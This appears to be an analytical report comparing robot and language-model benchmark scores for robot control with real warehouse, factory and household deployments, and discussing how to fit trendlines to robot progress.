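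Good software isn't enough by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%, using the same functions as GPT-6 Astra.

Giving a model prepared motions to choose from can also limit its performance. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra chose movements directly from the camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials of the harder object-selection test, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. When it had to choose from a menu of prepared motions described in text, its success rate was only 25% on an easier test.

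In the CaP-X test environment, models wrote worse programs when given raw camera images, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. The programs improved when a second model described the scene in words and reported what had changed after each step. GPT-6 Astra's results with raw images suggest that not every model has this weakness.

### Waiting for the model

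GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to choose its next movement, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). It is also too large to run on board a robot, so it depends on an internet connection.

A simulation can pause during these delays, as in X2Real. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, includes a 30-second simulated walk that took 250 model calls. The calls averaged about 40 seconds each, for a total wait of almost 2.8 hours. RoboDojo's limit also counts movement steps, not the time spent choosing them.

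A physical arm can usually hold still over a table while it waits, but a robot that is losing its balance can't. A robot carrying out a long movement chosen in advance also can't respond to a slip halfway through.

One solution is to finish the program before the robot starts. In the trials that EconoTimes describes, programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5 ran 30 times on each of eight tasks and succeeded 92.1% of the time. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) takes the same approach on RoboDojo, with code that reads the camera images and joint positions but never calls a model. Such programs run quickly and cheaply, but they can recover only from problems the code already covers.

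Another solution is to have a language model do the planning and a faster policy control the robot's movements. Galbot's team combined GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 and reached a 48% success rate on a subset of RoboDojo tasks. Astra corrected mistakes about which object to handle and moved the gripper into a good position before π0.5 took over.

### RoboDojo-RC and its 97% score

RoboDojo-RC comes from robocurve, a startup that builds tests for general models on physical robots. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, says robocurve has also released an open-source testing framework called Inspect Robots.

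RoboDojo-RC compares general language models on physical robots and groups its tasks into tiers of difficulty, unlike the original RoboDojo, which a separate organization runs. Scores on the two can't be compared directly.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% on RoboDojo-RC's Tier 1. This can't be the share of trials it completed. Tier 1 had 120 trials, and in one group of 20 the success rate was 60%, or 12 successes. Even if the model had completed all the other 100 trials, its success rate would have been:

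**(100 + 12) / 120 = 93.3%**

The 97% most likely includes partial credit, which would make it a progress score. A score of 97% over 120 trials requires 116.4 points. If the 112 possible successes earned one point each, the eight failures would have to earn the other 4.4, or 0.55 points each, which is plausible for a robot that picks up an object and then puts it in the wrong place. The original RoboDojo reports both a progress score and a success rate, which were 29.0 and 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

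Unequal weighting could also produce the 97%, but only if the group of 20 trials counted for no more than 7.5% of the score, although it made up 16.7% of the trials. Either way, the Tier 1 success rate is at most 93.3%. The weak group's 12 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

On the hardest tasks, the model succeeded in about one attempt in ten. According to Playground, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model fees. Those figures appear to include failed attempts, because Playground calculates that raising the success rate to 90% would alone reduce them to about 3 minutes and $12. If so, a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12, and most of the expense comes from needing about ten attempts per success.

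Ember-0, another physical test, has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 trials of each, and covers tool use and soft objects as well as simple grasping. The success rate more than doubled in two months, from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt; all 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt task, across every model, had failed. XDOF, the company behind the test, expects it to become saturated soon.

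### AA-Robotics and AA-Robotics-Sim

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, released a preview of AA-Robotics, a test in which language models control physical robot arms in the company's lab. AA-Robotics-Sim, which followed in November, uses a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, a camera in its head and three-fingered hands.

The simulated test has ten tasks, including playing a toy piano and watering plants. The model gets five practice trials at a task, then keeps only its notes and code for the ten test scenes. Each scene has a different room, lighting and layout, and details of the task also change, such as the melody or the shelf where a box belongs. Every test trial starts from a fresh copy of the saved files, so the model can't learn from one test scene to the next.

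| Model | Score, with partial credit | Successful trials out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every trial with the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model reached its destination in every navigation trial. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it completed 21 of the 60 trials on the other six.

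The failures were concentrated in ordinary housework. The nine models made 90 attempts to put a dish in a dishwasher, and only five dishes ended up in the rack. The laundry task requires moving everything from a chair into a washing machine, but no trial ended with even one item inside. Practice with notes and code evidently wasn't enough for these tasks. They require the robot to grasp a dish or a piece of cloth securely and guide it into a confined space, while the piano and abacus tasks require reasoning followed by a few accurate touches.

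### Robots' Last Exam

Robots' Last Exam tests whole jobs, such as making a latte or scanning a customer's shopping. It recreates workplaces in simulation, including working equipment. For example, the barcode scanner registers an item only if the barcode is in view. Each model receives an order but no step-by-step instructions, and gets one attempt at each of 16 jobs.

新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！* (2026) reports results for two versions of the test. The headline result, that all nine models scored zero, comes from the version in which they control a simulated Astribot S1, a mobile robot with two arms. In the other version, they control two free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs in that version, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one.

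With floating grippers, the models don't have to work out how a jointed arm can reach a position without blocking another movement. Both versions used the same jobs and models, so the results suggest that controlling the robot's body is a major obstacle. However, with only 16 attempts, a score of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 17%.

The length of the jobs is another obstacle. The developers tested 80 steps separately, each starting from a correctly prepared scene, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of them. If a job consisted of five such steps, each with the same independent chance of success, the model would finish the whole job about 3% of the time. In a complete job, the model also has to work with the results of its earlier steps, so loosely packed coffee grounds or a slightly misplaced cup can ruin a later step.

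Claude Fable 5.2 may have done best because it programmed more. On the long jobs, 38% of its requests involved code or files, compared with none of GPT-6.2 Astra's. But Fable's runs averaged about five hours and 54 million tokens of input, which would be impractical for an everyday task like making coffee.

To check the simulation, the developers had GPT-6 Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a trash bag. The finished programs succeeded in 85.6% of physical trials, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. These results support the accuracy of the simulated physics for those three tasks, but the tasks are much shorter than the jobs in the exam.

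### RoboColiseum's separate skills

RoboColiseum has 78 simulated tasks, with separate scores for following instructions, understanding space, coping with disturbances and general manipulation. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 points overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99, according to 机器之心. Two specialized robot policies scored slightly higher, at 77.54 and 76.92.

The totals are similar, but physical skill differs greatly. On general manipulation, four language models scored between 39 and 47 points, compared with 63 to 66 for the specialized policies. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol made up the difference by scoring higher than the policies on following instructions and understanding space. GPT-6 Astra fitted a round block into a hole but missed the charging port on a phone. When it had to control 20 finger joints per hand, it never got a stable grip on a bowl.

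The language models also scored lower on following instructions when the organizers added noise to the camera images, blocked part of the view and dropped frames. Opus 5.5 lost about 20 points, GPT-6 Astra lost 32 and GPT-6.1 Sol lost 77.

### Why one model scores from 0% to 97%

The spread remains when the model stays the same, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results show.

| Test | Setting | Measure | Result |
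| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboDojo-RC, Tier 1 | Physical robots | Probably a progress score | 97% |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Simulated humanoid, after practice | Success rate | 61% |
| Ember-0 | Physical two-armed robot | Success rate | 41.2% |
| RoboDojo-RC, hardest tasks | Physical robots | Success rate | About 10% |
| Robots' Last Exam | Floating grippers, whole jobs | Success rate | 6% (1 of 16) |
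| Robots' Last Exam | Simulated two-armed robot, whole jobs | Success rate | 0% (0 of 16) |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Both RoboDojo-RC results come from the same benchmark, and partial credit can't account for much of a gap that wide. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in the original RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, compared with 0.7% for the best trained policy. But Astra never inserted the tubes in a rack, while the policy DM0.5 succeeded in 59.3% of trials. Astra also built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for another policy. The more a test's tasks resemble block pushing rather than tube insertion or tower building, the more the test will favor language models over trained policies.

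The interface also has a large effect, as the floating grippers and ready-made tools show. AA-Robotics-Sim's interface lets models practice, whereas each attempt in Robots' Last Exam starts without prior practice.

Differences in scoring explain a smaller part of the disagreement. Partial credit adds ten points to GPT-6.2 Astra's result on AA-Robotics-Sim, while Robots' Last Exam gives a model no credit for a task that fails at the last step. None of these percentages accounts for the model's thinking time. Including it would lower the model's standing against people on every test in the table.

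### Coding skill and robot skill

Models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots. Playground compared 21 language models' results on 13 coding benchmarks with their ratings in its Robot Intelligence Index, which combines many robot tests. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. With only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.57 to 0.92. Several of the models also come from the same companies, so they aren't fully independent.

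The newest leading models control robots better than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above that trend, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above it. On the index's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival, so these two models have about nine times and three times the predicted odds. GPT-6.2 Sol is 237 points above the trend, but its rating is based on a single robot benchmark.

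Playground believes that AI companies are training their models specifically to control robots. The evidence is consistent with this, since the extra robot skill remains after adjusting for coding and general intelligence, and some new models lack it. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose less, from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose 317 points. GPT-6 Astra's original training reportedly included recordings of teleoperated robots, so more training of that kind is plausible, but Playground acknowledges that its public results are not enough to identify the cause.

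Better spatial reasoning could produce the same pattern without any robot training. Williams notes that OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with 3D models the system had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. Coding benchmarks mostly test work with text, so their scores could fail to reflect an improvement in judging positions and shapes.

The models' methods also cast doubt on the idea that they control robots well because they write good code. GPT-6 Astra led RoboDojo by calling one movement function repeatedly, and GPT-6.2 Astra did no programming on the long jobs in Robots' Last Exam. Coding and robot control may instead depend on the same ability to use tools, notice errors and correct them over many steps. That would explain the correlation, but not why some new models are so far above the trend.

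Tests on unfamiliar robots could help distinguish between these explanations. On a robot with an unusual body, a model's advantage should shrink if it came from training on common robot arms, but much of it should remain if it came from better spatial reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's 13.5-point lead on the simulated humanoid, a Unitree G1, is slight evidence for a broader ability, although the G1 is a common research robot and could also have appeared in the model's training.

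## Comparing scores with the practical work robots do

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores ranged from 0% to 97%, but none came from a robot doing paid work. A company that uses a robot needs to know how much of its assigned work the robot finishes, how much help it needs and what it costs. Developers publish less of this information than benchmark scores, and most of it describes their own products.

The broadest outside check is Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review for Epoch AI. They defined 14 practical tasks, 11 of which involve handling objects, and looked for the best robot of any shape at each task. They then collected evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and assigned each task to one of five stages.

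| Stage | What it means | Manipulation tasks in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting parcels, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
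| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in a limited area or role | None |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality | Picking and placing varied items |

The task definitions are stricter about transfer to unfamiliar objects than most benchmarks are. To pass the small-object task, a robot must insert keys or cards that were not in its training data, so a perfect score with one practiced lock would not be enough. The furniture task requires the robot to assemble an unfamiliar piece of furniture in at most four times as long as a person would take.

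The stages are still judgments based on papers, company videos and interviews with roboticists, and a company's claim can be hard to check. The best way to test a benchmark score against practice is to compare the benchmark with the closest paid job and see what the success rate leaves out. Amazon has published enough about its warehouse robots to make this comparison in detail.

### Warehouse picking

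Amazon's Vulcan system has separate stations for stowing items on fabric shelves and for picking them off. Hudson and colleagues studied the stowing robots. At a picking station, one arm holds back the elastic bands while another pulls out the ordered product with a suction cup. Park, Kulick and colleagues report in *Vulcan Pick* that the picking robots succeeded in 90.9% of attempts in a working warehouse.

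That rate counts only the items the robots tried to extract. Between January and March 2025, the warehouse assigned the station 6,561 requests. The robots attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690, or 71.5% of the total. Most of the others went to people because the software couldn't identify the item or find a safe way to grip it.

The warehouse had also filtered out requests that looked too difficult. Without this filter, planning failed on more than 60% of requests. Park and colleagues designed the system to handle up to 80% of customer requests. If 80% passed the filter and the robots completed 71.5% of those, the robots would fill about 57% of all requests.

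BTW Media, which analyzed Amazon's published evidence, argues that both measured rates are useful. An engineer can use the 90.9% to judge how well the robot carries out a pick, and a warehouse manager can use the 71.5% to judge how much of the assigned work it does. Refusing a risky pick is often sensible, but a mobile robot then has to carry the whole shelf to a person.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Rivière and Denain's estimate, based on interviews with roboticists, that such warehouse robots are over 99% reliable. The roboticists may have meant something narrower than completing the task, such as avoiding damage. Vulcan's stowing robots avoided damage in 99.8% of attempts but completed the task in only 85.9%. The published completion rates are a better guide to how much work the robots do.

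Claims about speed also differ. In May, Inbound Logistics (2025) repeated Amazon's claim that Vulcan was slightly faster than the average person at stowing. Hudson and colleagues measured it as 8% slower over March. But in a separate test, one station averaged 308 to 326 items an hour, depending on the software, so Amazon's claim could be true of a station that was performing well.

The stowing system saves labor even though its robots are no faster than people. One person feeds three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person stowing by hand. However, 4.8% of attempts end in a defect, such as a dropped item or one left hanging out of its bin. At these rates, each robot would create about 13 defects an hour for somebody to fix. The amount of labor saved depends on how long each defect takes to fix, which Amazon hasn't published.

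The published evidence on Amazon's Vulcan robots fits the pilot stage better than production. Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* reported in May 2025 that the system had finished a pilot and was ready for beta testing. The stowing pilot used six robots in Spokane, Washington, and Amazon planned to add 30 more, according to BTW Media. Fortune (2025) reported plans for further sites in the United States and Germany in 2026.

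By October 2026, Amazon had more than a million robots but only a few thousand arms that handle products or packages, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which draws on an interview with Amazon's Scott Dresser. The company expected to more than double its number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025).

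Boston Dynamics' Stretch is a stronger example of production deployment. It unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor and is fully available for sale, at an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Rivière and Denain judged it faster than people. But an employee has to bring it to each container, and lifting boxes takes much less dexterity than pulling one product out of a crowded shelf.

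### Sorting parcels and inserting connectors

The humanoid robot company Figure released an uncut one-hour video of its robot sorting parcels. The robot turned boxes so their barcodes faced the right way and flattened plastic packages so a scanner could read them. Figure claimed 95% accuracy. Rivière and Denain estimated that the robot was about four times slower than a worker, and they knew of no commercial use, so they rated the task as validated in the lab.

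Robots were already doing a simpler version of the job routinely. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes Robin, an Amazon arm that lifts single parcels from a pile and places them on mobile robots. In a test on working machines, its best version succeeded in 93.7% of about 1.16 million picks. By 2024, Robin was working in dozens of warehouses and had made three billion picks, according to BTW Media.

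Robin's success rate in that test was slightly lower than the one Figure claims, yet Amazon uses Robin on a very large scale. A warehouse can tolerate a 6% failure rate when the robot can try again or another process can take the parcel. The same rate would be unacceptable if every failure broke something or stopped the line.

The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The task is demanding because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. But even 99% reliability may leave a lot of work for people. If a pack had ten connectors and the failures were independent, about one pack in ten would have at least one failed insertion.

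In a laboratory study, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector, including USB and HDMI, with 100% success but took 27 seconds for each. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted their full task of connecting several cables inside a cramped PC case and getting the computer to start. CATL's robots could therefore be as good as people at their own station while the general task remains unsolved.

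### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025, roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges for humanoid robots. They cover five events, such as laundry and tool use, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Holson expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest ones. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American.

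Physical Intelligence's robots were far from reliable at these tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% and progress score of 72%. The company fine-tuned its π0.6 model for the tasks, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. A model without the same robot pretraining completed none of the tasks and had a progress score of 9%, which is good evidence that pretraining helped.

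The results also showed that some common assumptions about hardware were wrong. In *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, the challenge's designer admits having thought that using a key or turning a sock inside out would require a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence did both with simple grippers. However, two gold tasks were physically impossible for its robot, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

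In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a person drops a keyring with at least two keys into the robot's hand. Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table, which made the task easier in one respect. It was about five times slower than a person, a typical pace for robots doing precise work. ByteDance's robot could thread a shoelace through a shoe's eyelets 83% of the time, also at about a fifth of human speed. Rivière and Denain found no demonstration with other shoes.

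*This New Robot Could Be The Next Step In Replacing Humans* (Hively, 2026) describes a robot from the startup Eka that screws in a lightbulb and handles keys. Eka trains its system in simulations that include forces, rather than mainly on demonstrations. These results can't be compared with the 52% without a count of successes and attempts. In the interview with Scientific American, Holson names reliability and safety as the main remaining obstacles, and says that a different table, light or sock could make Physical Intelligence's robot fail.

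### Laundry, kitchens and furniture

Folding is one of the household tasks robots do best, especially when the items are all alike. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without intervention, with a success rate of 99.4%. It has also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed a quality check.

DYNA says the napkin robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at about 60% of human speed. The claim that it worked unaided for that long is more impressive than its speed. The figures imply that a person folds about one napkin a minute, which seems slow unless the fold is elaborate.

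Mixed clothing is harder to fold. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on items such as jeans. Its robot takes about five times as long as a person to fold towels and about 20 times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. The company's π0.6 model has also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, which is better evidence of transfer than most developers provide.

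Two weeks after Rivière and Denain's review, Physical Intelligence published its first results from partners' commercial sites. A laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners ran without help 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packaged 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). These are the company's own figures. A robot can work without help and still fold badly, so the 92% isn't a success rate. It implies about five minutes of human help an hour, so one person could in theory look after several robots. The Sea Breeze result is evidence that folding mixed laundry had reached the pilot stage.

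Folding is only part of doing the laundry. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Robohub, October 2026) that no robot could reliably do the whole job, from sorting clothes and loading the washer to hanging, folding and ironing. That fits the simulated tests from November, in which language models never got an item into a washing machine.

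Kitchen cleaning is a similar collection of partly solved jobs. Figure's robot has loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, about 40% slower than a person, but it handled only larger items, not forks and knives. Physical Intelligence's robots have wiped counters and put things away in unfamiliar homes. By February 2026, no robot had combined loading the dishwasher, putting clean items away and wiping the surfaces. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a Stanford AI Index finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. That average depends heavily on which tasks it includes, so it doesn't conflict with a 95% success rate on T-shirts.

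Furniture assembly was furthest behind. In the closest demonstration Rivière and Denain found, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held shelf planks in place while a person drove all the screws. The robot handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

### Practical tasks compared

The table gives the most specific figures for each case. Almost all the success rates come from the companies. Amazon's are the best documented, because people checked the outcomes and the papers include the failures. Stretch's rate comes from interviews. The stages come from Rivière and Denain, except for Vulcan, CATL and DYNA, where the table describes the specific use. Robots improved quickly during 2026, so the older figures may understate what robots can do now.

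| Task and robot | Success rate | Speed relative to a person | Interventions | Transfer | Stage | Date of figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stowing products (Vulcan) | 85.9% of attempts | 92% | 4.8% of attempts leave a defect to fix | New products, same type of shelf | Pilot | Early 2025 |
| Picking products (Vulcan) | 90.9% of attempts, 71.5% of requests | Not reported | 19.4% of requests go to people after planning fails | New products, same type of shelf | Pilot | January–March 2025 |
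| Unloading boxes (Stretch) | Over 99%, from interviews | Appears faster | An employee moves it into place | Boxes of different weights | Production | February 2026 |
| Sorting parcels (Figure) | 95% | About 25% | Recovered by itself during one hour | Not shown | Validated in lab | By February 2026 |
| Inserting battery connectors (CATL) | 99% | About 100% | Not reported | Not reported | In factory use | By February 2026 |
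| Using a key (Physical Intelligence) | 52% average over its Robot Olympics tasks | About 20% | Not reported | Not shown | Significant limits in lab | December 2025; speed, February 2026 |
| Folding napkins (DYNA) | 99.4% | About 60% | None in 24 hours | New places | In commercial use for towels and napkins | By February 2026 |
| Folding mixed laundry (Physical Intelligence) | 75–95% | About 5–20% | Help needed 8% of the time at a cleaner's | New items in a new home | Validated in lab | February 2026 |
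| Loading a dishwasher (Figure) | Not reported | About 60% | Not reported | Not shown | Significant limits in lab, for the whole kitchen | By February 2026 |
| Assembling furniture (Berkeley) | No complete assembly | Not reported | A person drives every screw | Not shown | Early research | By February 2026 |

### Why a robot can match people at one station and fail at home

Engineers can redesign a workstation around a robot. Vulcan, for example, uses separate machines to do the stowing that a person does with two hands. The shelves always arrive in the same place, and the robot never has to open a door or step over objects on the floor.

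The station also limits which objects the robot has to handle. A stowing robot can choose from up to 32 waiting items to find a good match between an item and a space. A picking robot has less choice because it must extract the exact product a customer bought, which may be one reason it refuses so many requests. A home robot has even less choice because it can't skip a shirt that is hard to pick up when doing the laundry.

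Warehouses have procedures for handling robot failures. At Vulcan's picking stations, a conveyor below the bin catches falling items, and software sends failed requests to a person. Park and colleagues also raised the success rate from 86% to 91% by having the camera track the item during each pick, so the robot could adjust when the item moved. In a home, the owner usually has to deal with a failure, and a broken glass or a puddle may take longer to clean up than the original chore.

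Longer hours can make up for a robot's slowness only if it is fast enough. If each robot ran for 20 hours a day and failures added no extra time, a Vulcan stowing robot working at the speed in the table would do as much as a person does in about 18 hours. DYNA's robot would do 12 hours' worth of a person's work, and Figure's parcel sorter would do only five hours' worth, less than one ordinary shift. These are upper limits, and the robots would need to keep running to reach them. During its trial, the Vulcan picking station operated for about six hours on weekdays.

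Speed matters less in homes, but a robot's cost is harder to recover there. Rivière and Denain put the average price of a professional cleaner's visit in the United States at $175. A $20,000 robot that replaced a weekly visit would pay for itself in a little over two years. A $130,000 robot, the price they give for Figure's robot, would take about 14 years, even if it did everything the cleaner did and never needed repairs.

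Broader ability also takes more training data. Holson estimated in Scientific American that each step toward handling new surroundings and objects needs about ten times as much. A factory can avoid the need for much of that data by keeping the surroundings and objects the same.

### Whether benchmarks would have predicted these deployments

Amazon's own competition is the benchmark that most closely matches a later deployment. Twenty-six teams entered the first Amazon Picking Challenge in 2015 with robots built to take products from a warehouse shelf. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll et al., 2016) concluded that the technology was mature enough to start exploring automation of simple warehouse tasks.

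The winner of the 2017 picking task succeeded on 72% of its grasp attempts and took 30 seconds for each, or about 86 items an hour. This suggested that robots could eventually do the job, but didn't show when. Vulcan's picking trial began seven years later. The competition used dozens of products instead of millions, and Hudson and colleagues note that it didn't require robots to prevent damage or keep items from falling, two problems that still limit Vulcan.

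Newer benchmarks would have been misleading about some of the narrow jobs.

| Commercial use | Closest benchmark result | What a reader might have concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CATL's battery connectors | No policy plugged in RoboDojo's charger in July 2026 | Robots can't insert connectors |
| DYNA's towels and napkins | No policy completed any task on RoboColosseum's humanoid, including folding a towel, in autumn 2026 | Robots can't fold towels |
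| Physical Intelligence's warehouse packaging, 165 items an hour | π0.5 moved 64 items an hour in PhAIL | Robots are too slow for warehouse work |
| Stretch's box unloading | No close match among the tests compared earlier | Nothing either way |

If the companies' claims are accurate, the first two conclusions were already wrong before the benchmarks published their results. RoboDojo and RoboColosseum give each policy a fixed robot and about 100 demonstrations of a task. But a company with one profitable job can collect data for months, change the gripper, redesign the station and send the hard cases to people. The packaging comparison also involves a newer model than PhAIL's and a different task.

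Benchmark scores have matched the slow progress in homes more closely. Robots have scored low on BEHAVIOR's household activities and on AA-Robotics-Sim's dishwasher and laundry tasks. A low score on a broad test is therefore reasonable evidence that a robot would not work as a general home robot, but weak evidence that a robot built for one job can't do that job.

To predict how robots perform in narrow deployments, a benchmark would have to let each team prepare a station as a company would, then give the robot a full day's work there. It would count finished items, damage and minutes of human help, including help with requests the robot refused.

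## Fitting a trend to robot progress

Robot scores go out of date quickly. In July 2026, the best policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks averaged 8.8%, and within five months the best official entry had reached 68.9%. A trendline is a curve fitted to results like these over time, to show how fast robots are improving and where they might be in a year. Careful analysts can fit very different trendlines to the same results, because the line depends on choices they make beforehand.

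### Choosing what to plot

The tasks should stay the same, because a switch to an easier test can look like progress. Robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that keep adding new policies, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* Scores on PolaRiS, for example, correlate well with performance on physical robots, but the benchmark includes only the policies that its developers chose for their paper.

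The scores on a trend line also need to come from comparable trials. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), which introduces a simulated test environment, allows 300 steps for Physical Intelligence's π policies and 50 for a policy called CAP. The π policies benefit from time to retry. They also sometimes reach the goal and then undo it, so they score higher if the trial stops at the first success. Coding agents often get more generous conditions than VLAs. A technical report that tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks let it study the training demonstrations and greatly increased the number of steps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *GPT-6-Astra a-t-il atteint l'intelligence incarnée ?* (2026). A VLA's score under the original limits would not be a fair earlier point on the same trend line.

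Each point also needs a date, and the model's release date is usually best because laboratories often test old policies alongside new ones. For coding agents, the release date can still mislead, since better software around the same model raises its score. For example, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo ranged from 22.5% to 47.2% depending on the setup.

Many trendlines include only policies that set a new record. Such a line shows what the best robots can do, but it can never fall, and a lucky score remains the record until another policy beats it.

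The choice of measure also matters, because a trend in success rates could reach the human level years before a trend in speed does. *RoboEval* (2025) compared five policies on eight tasks, and the policy with the highest success rate led in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures. The fastest policies took 3 to 10 times as long as the human demonstrations.

### Why analysts convert success rates to odds

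If *p* is the success rate, the odds of success are:

**odds = p / (1 − p)**

| Success rate | Odds | Failures per 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.11 | 90 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

Raising a success rate from 50% to 59% or from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, but the second gain is much harder because it requires eliminating nine of every ten remaining failures. Odds reflect this difference better than percentage points do, since the first gain multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and the second by 11.

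Fitting the trend to odds also avoids impossible forecasts. On Ember-0, XDOF's test with a physical two-armed robot, the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released 75 days later. A straight line through those percentages would reach 100% in June 2027 and then keep rising. If the odds kept multiplying by the same factor every 75 days, the success rate would be about 93% that month and would approach 100% without passing it. Two points are too few to make either a serious forecast.

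Odds are unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%, because one trial can change them a lot. The table compares two policies on three sets of simulated trials, using results from NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard.

| Trials per policy | π0 successes | Cosmos3-Edge-Policy successes | Ratio of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 420 | 27 | 112 | 5 |
| 840 | 16 | 141 | 10 |
| 220 | 1 | 33 | 39 |

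The newer policy's odds of success are 5, 10 or 39 times π0's, depending on the set of tasks. One more success by π0 in the set that gives 39 would have lowered the ratio to 19.

### Playground's Robot Intelligence Index

The most prominent trendline for robots comes from Playground, which sells robot evaluations and so benefits from interest in them. Its Robot Intelligence Index combines many benchmarks into one rating for each policy. A lead of *d* points translates into odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

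**odds = 10^(d / 400)**

A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and about 120 points doubles the odds. In October 2024, the highest-rated policy was π0, at about 1250. In November 2026, it was GPT-6.2 Astra, at 2051. The lead of 801 points gives:

**10^(801 / 400) ≈ 101**

GPT-6.2 Astra would outscore π0 about 100 times for every loss. Playground's own figure is 104, and the difference comes from rounding π0's rating.

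Playground fitted one exponential curve to the leaders of the past two years and another to those since September 2026. The leader's odds against π0 double about every five months on the first curve and about every five weeks on the second. The odds rose 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. Nine of the ten highest-rated policies in November were less than three months old.

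The most relevant result for dexterity is on precision tasks, where Playground found no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, followed by a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds in three months. A robot can still be unreliable after such a rise. For example, a policy that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 17% of the time if its odds of success rose 21-fold.

### Does the acceleration hold up?

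The five-week figure depends heavily on two releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart in November and together added 281 points, which took the leader's odds from about 20 to 1 to 104 to 1. Without them, the record would stand at 1770. It had risen only 36 points in the nearly ten weeks between the releases of GPT-6 Astra, which was rated 1734, and Claude Fable 5.2. At that pace, the odds would double about every seven months, slower than the two-year trend.

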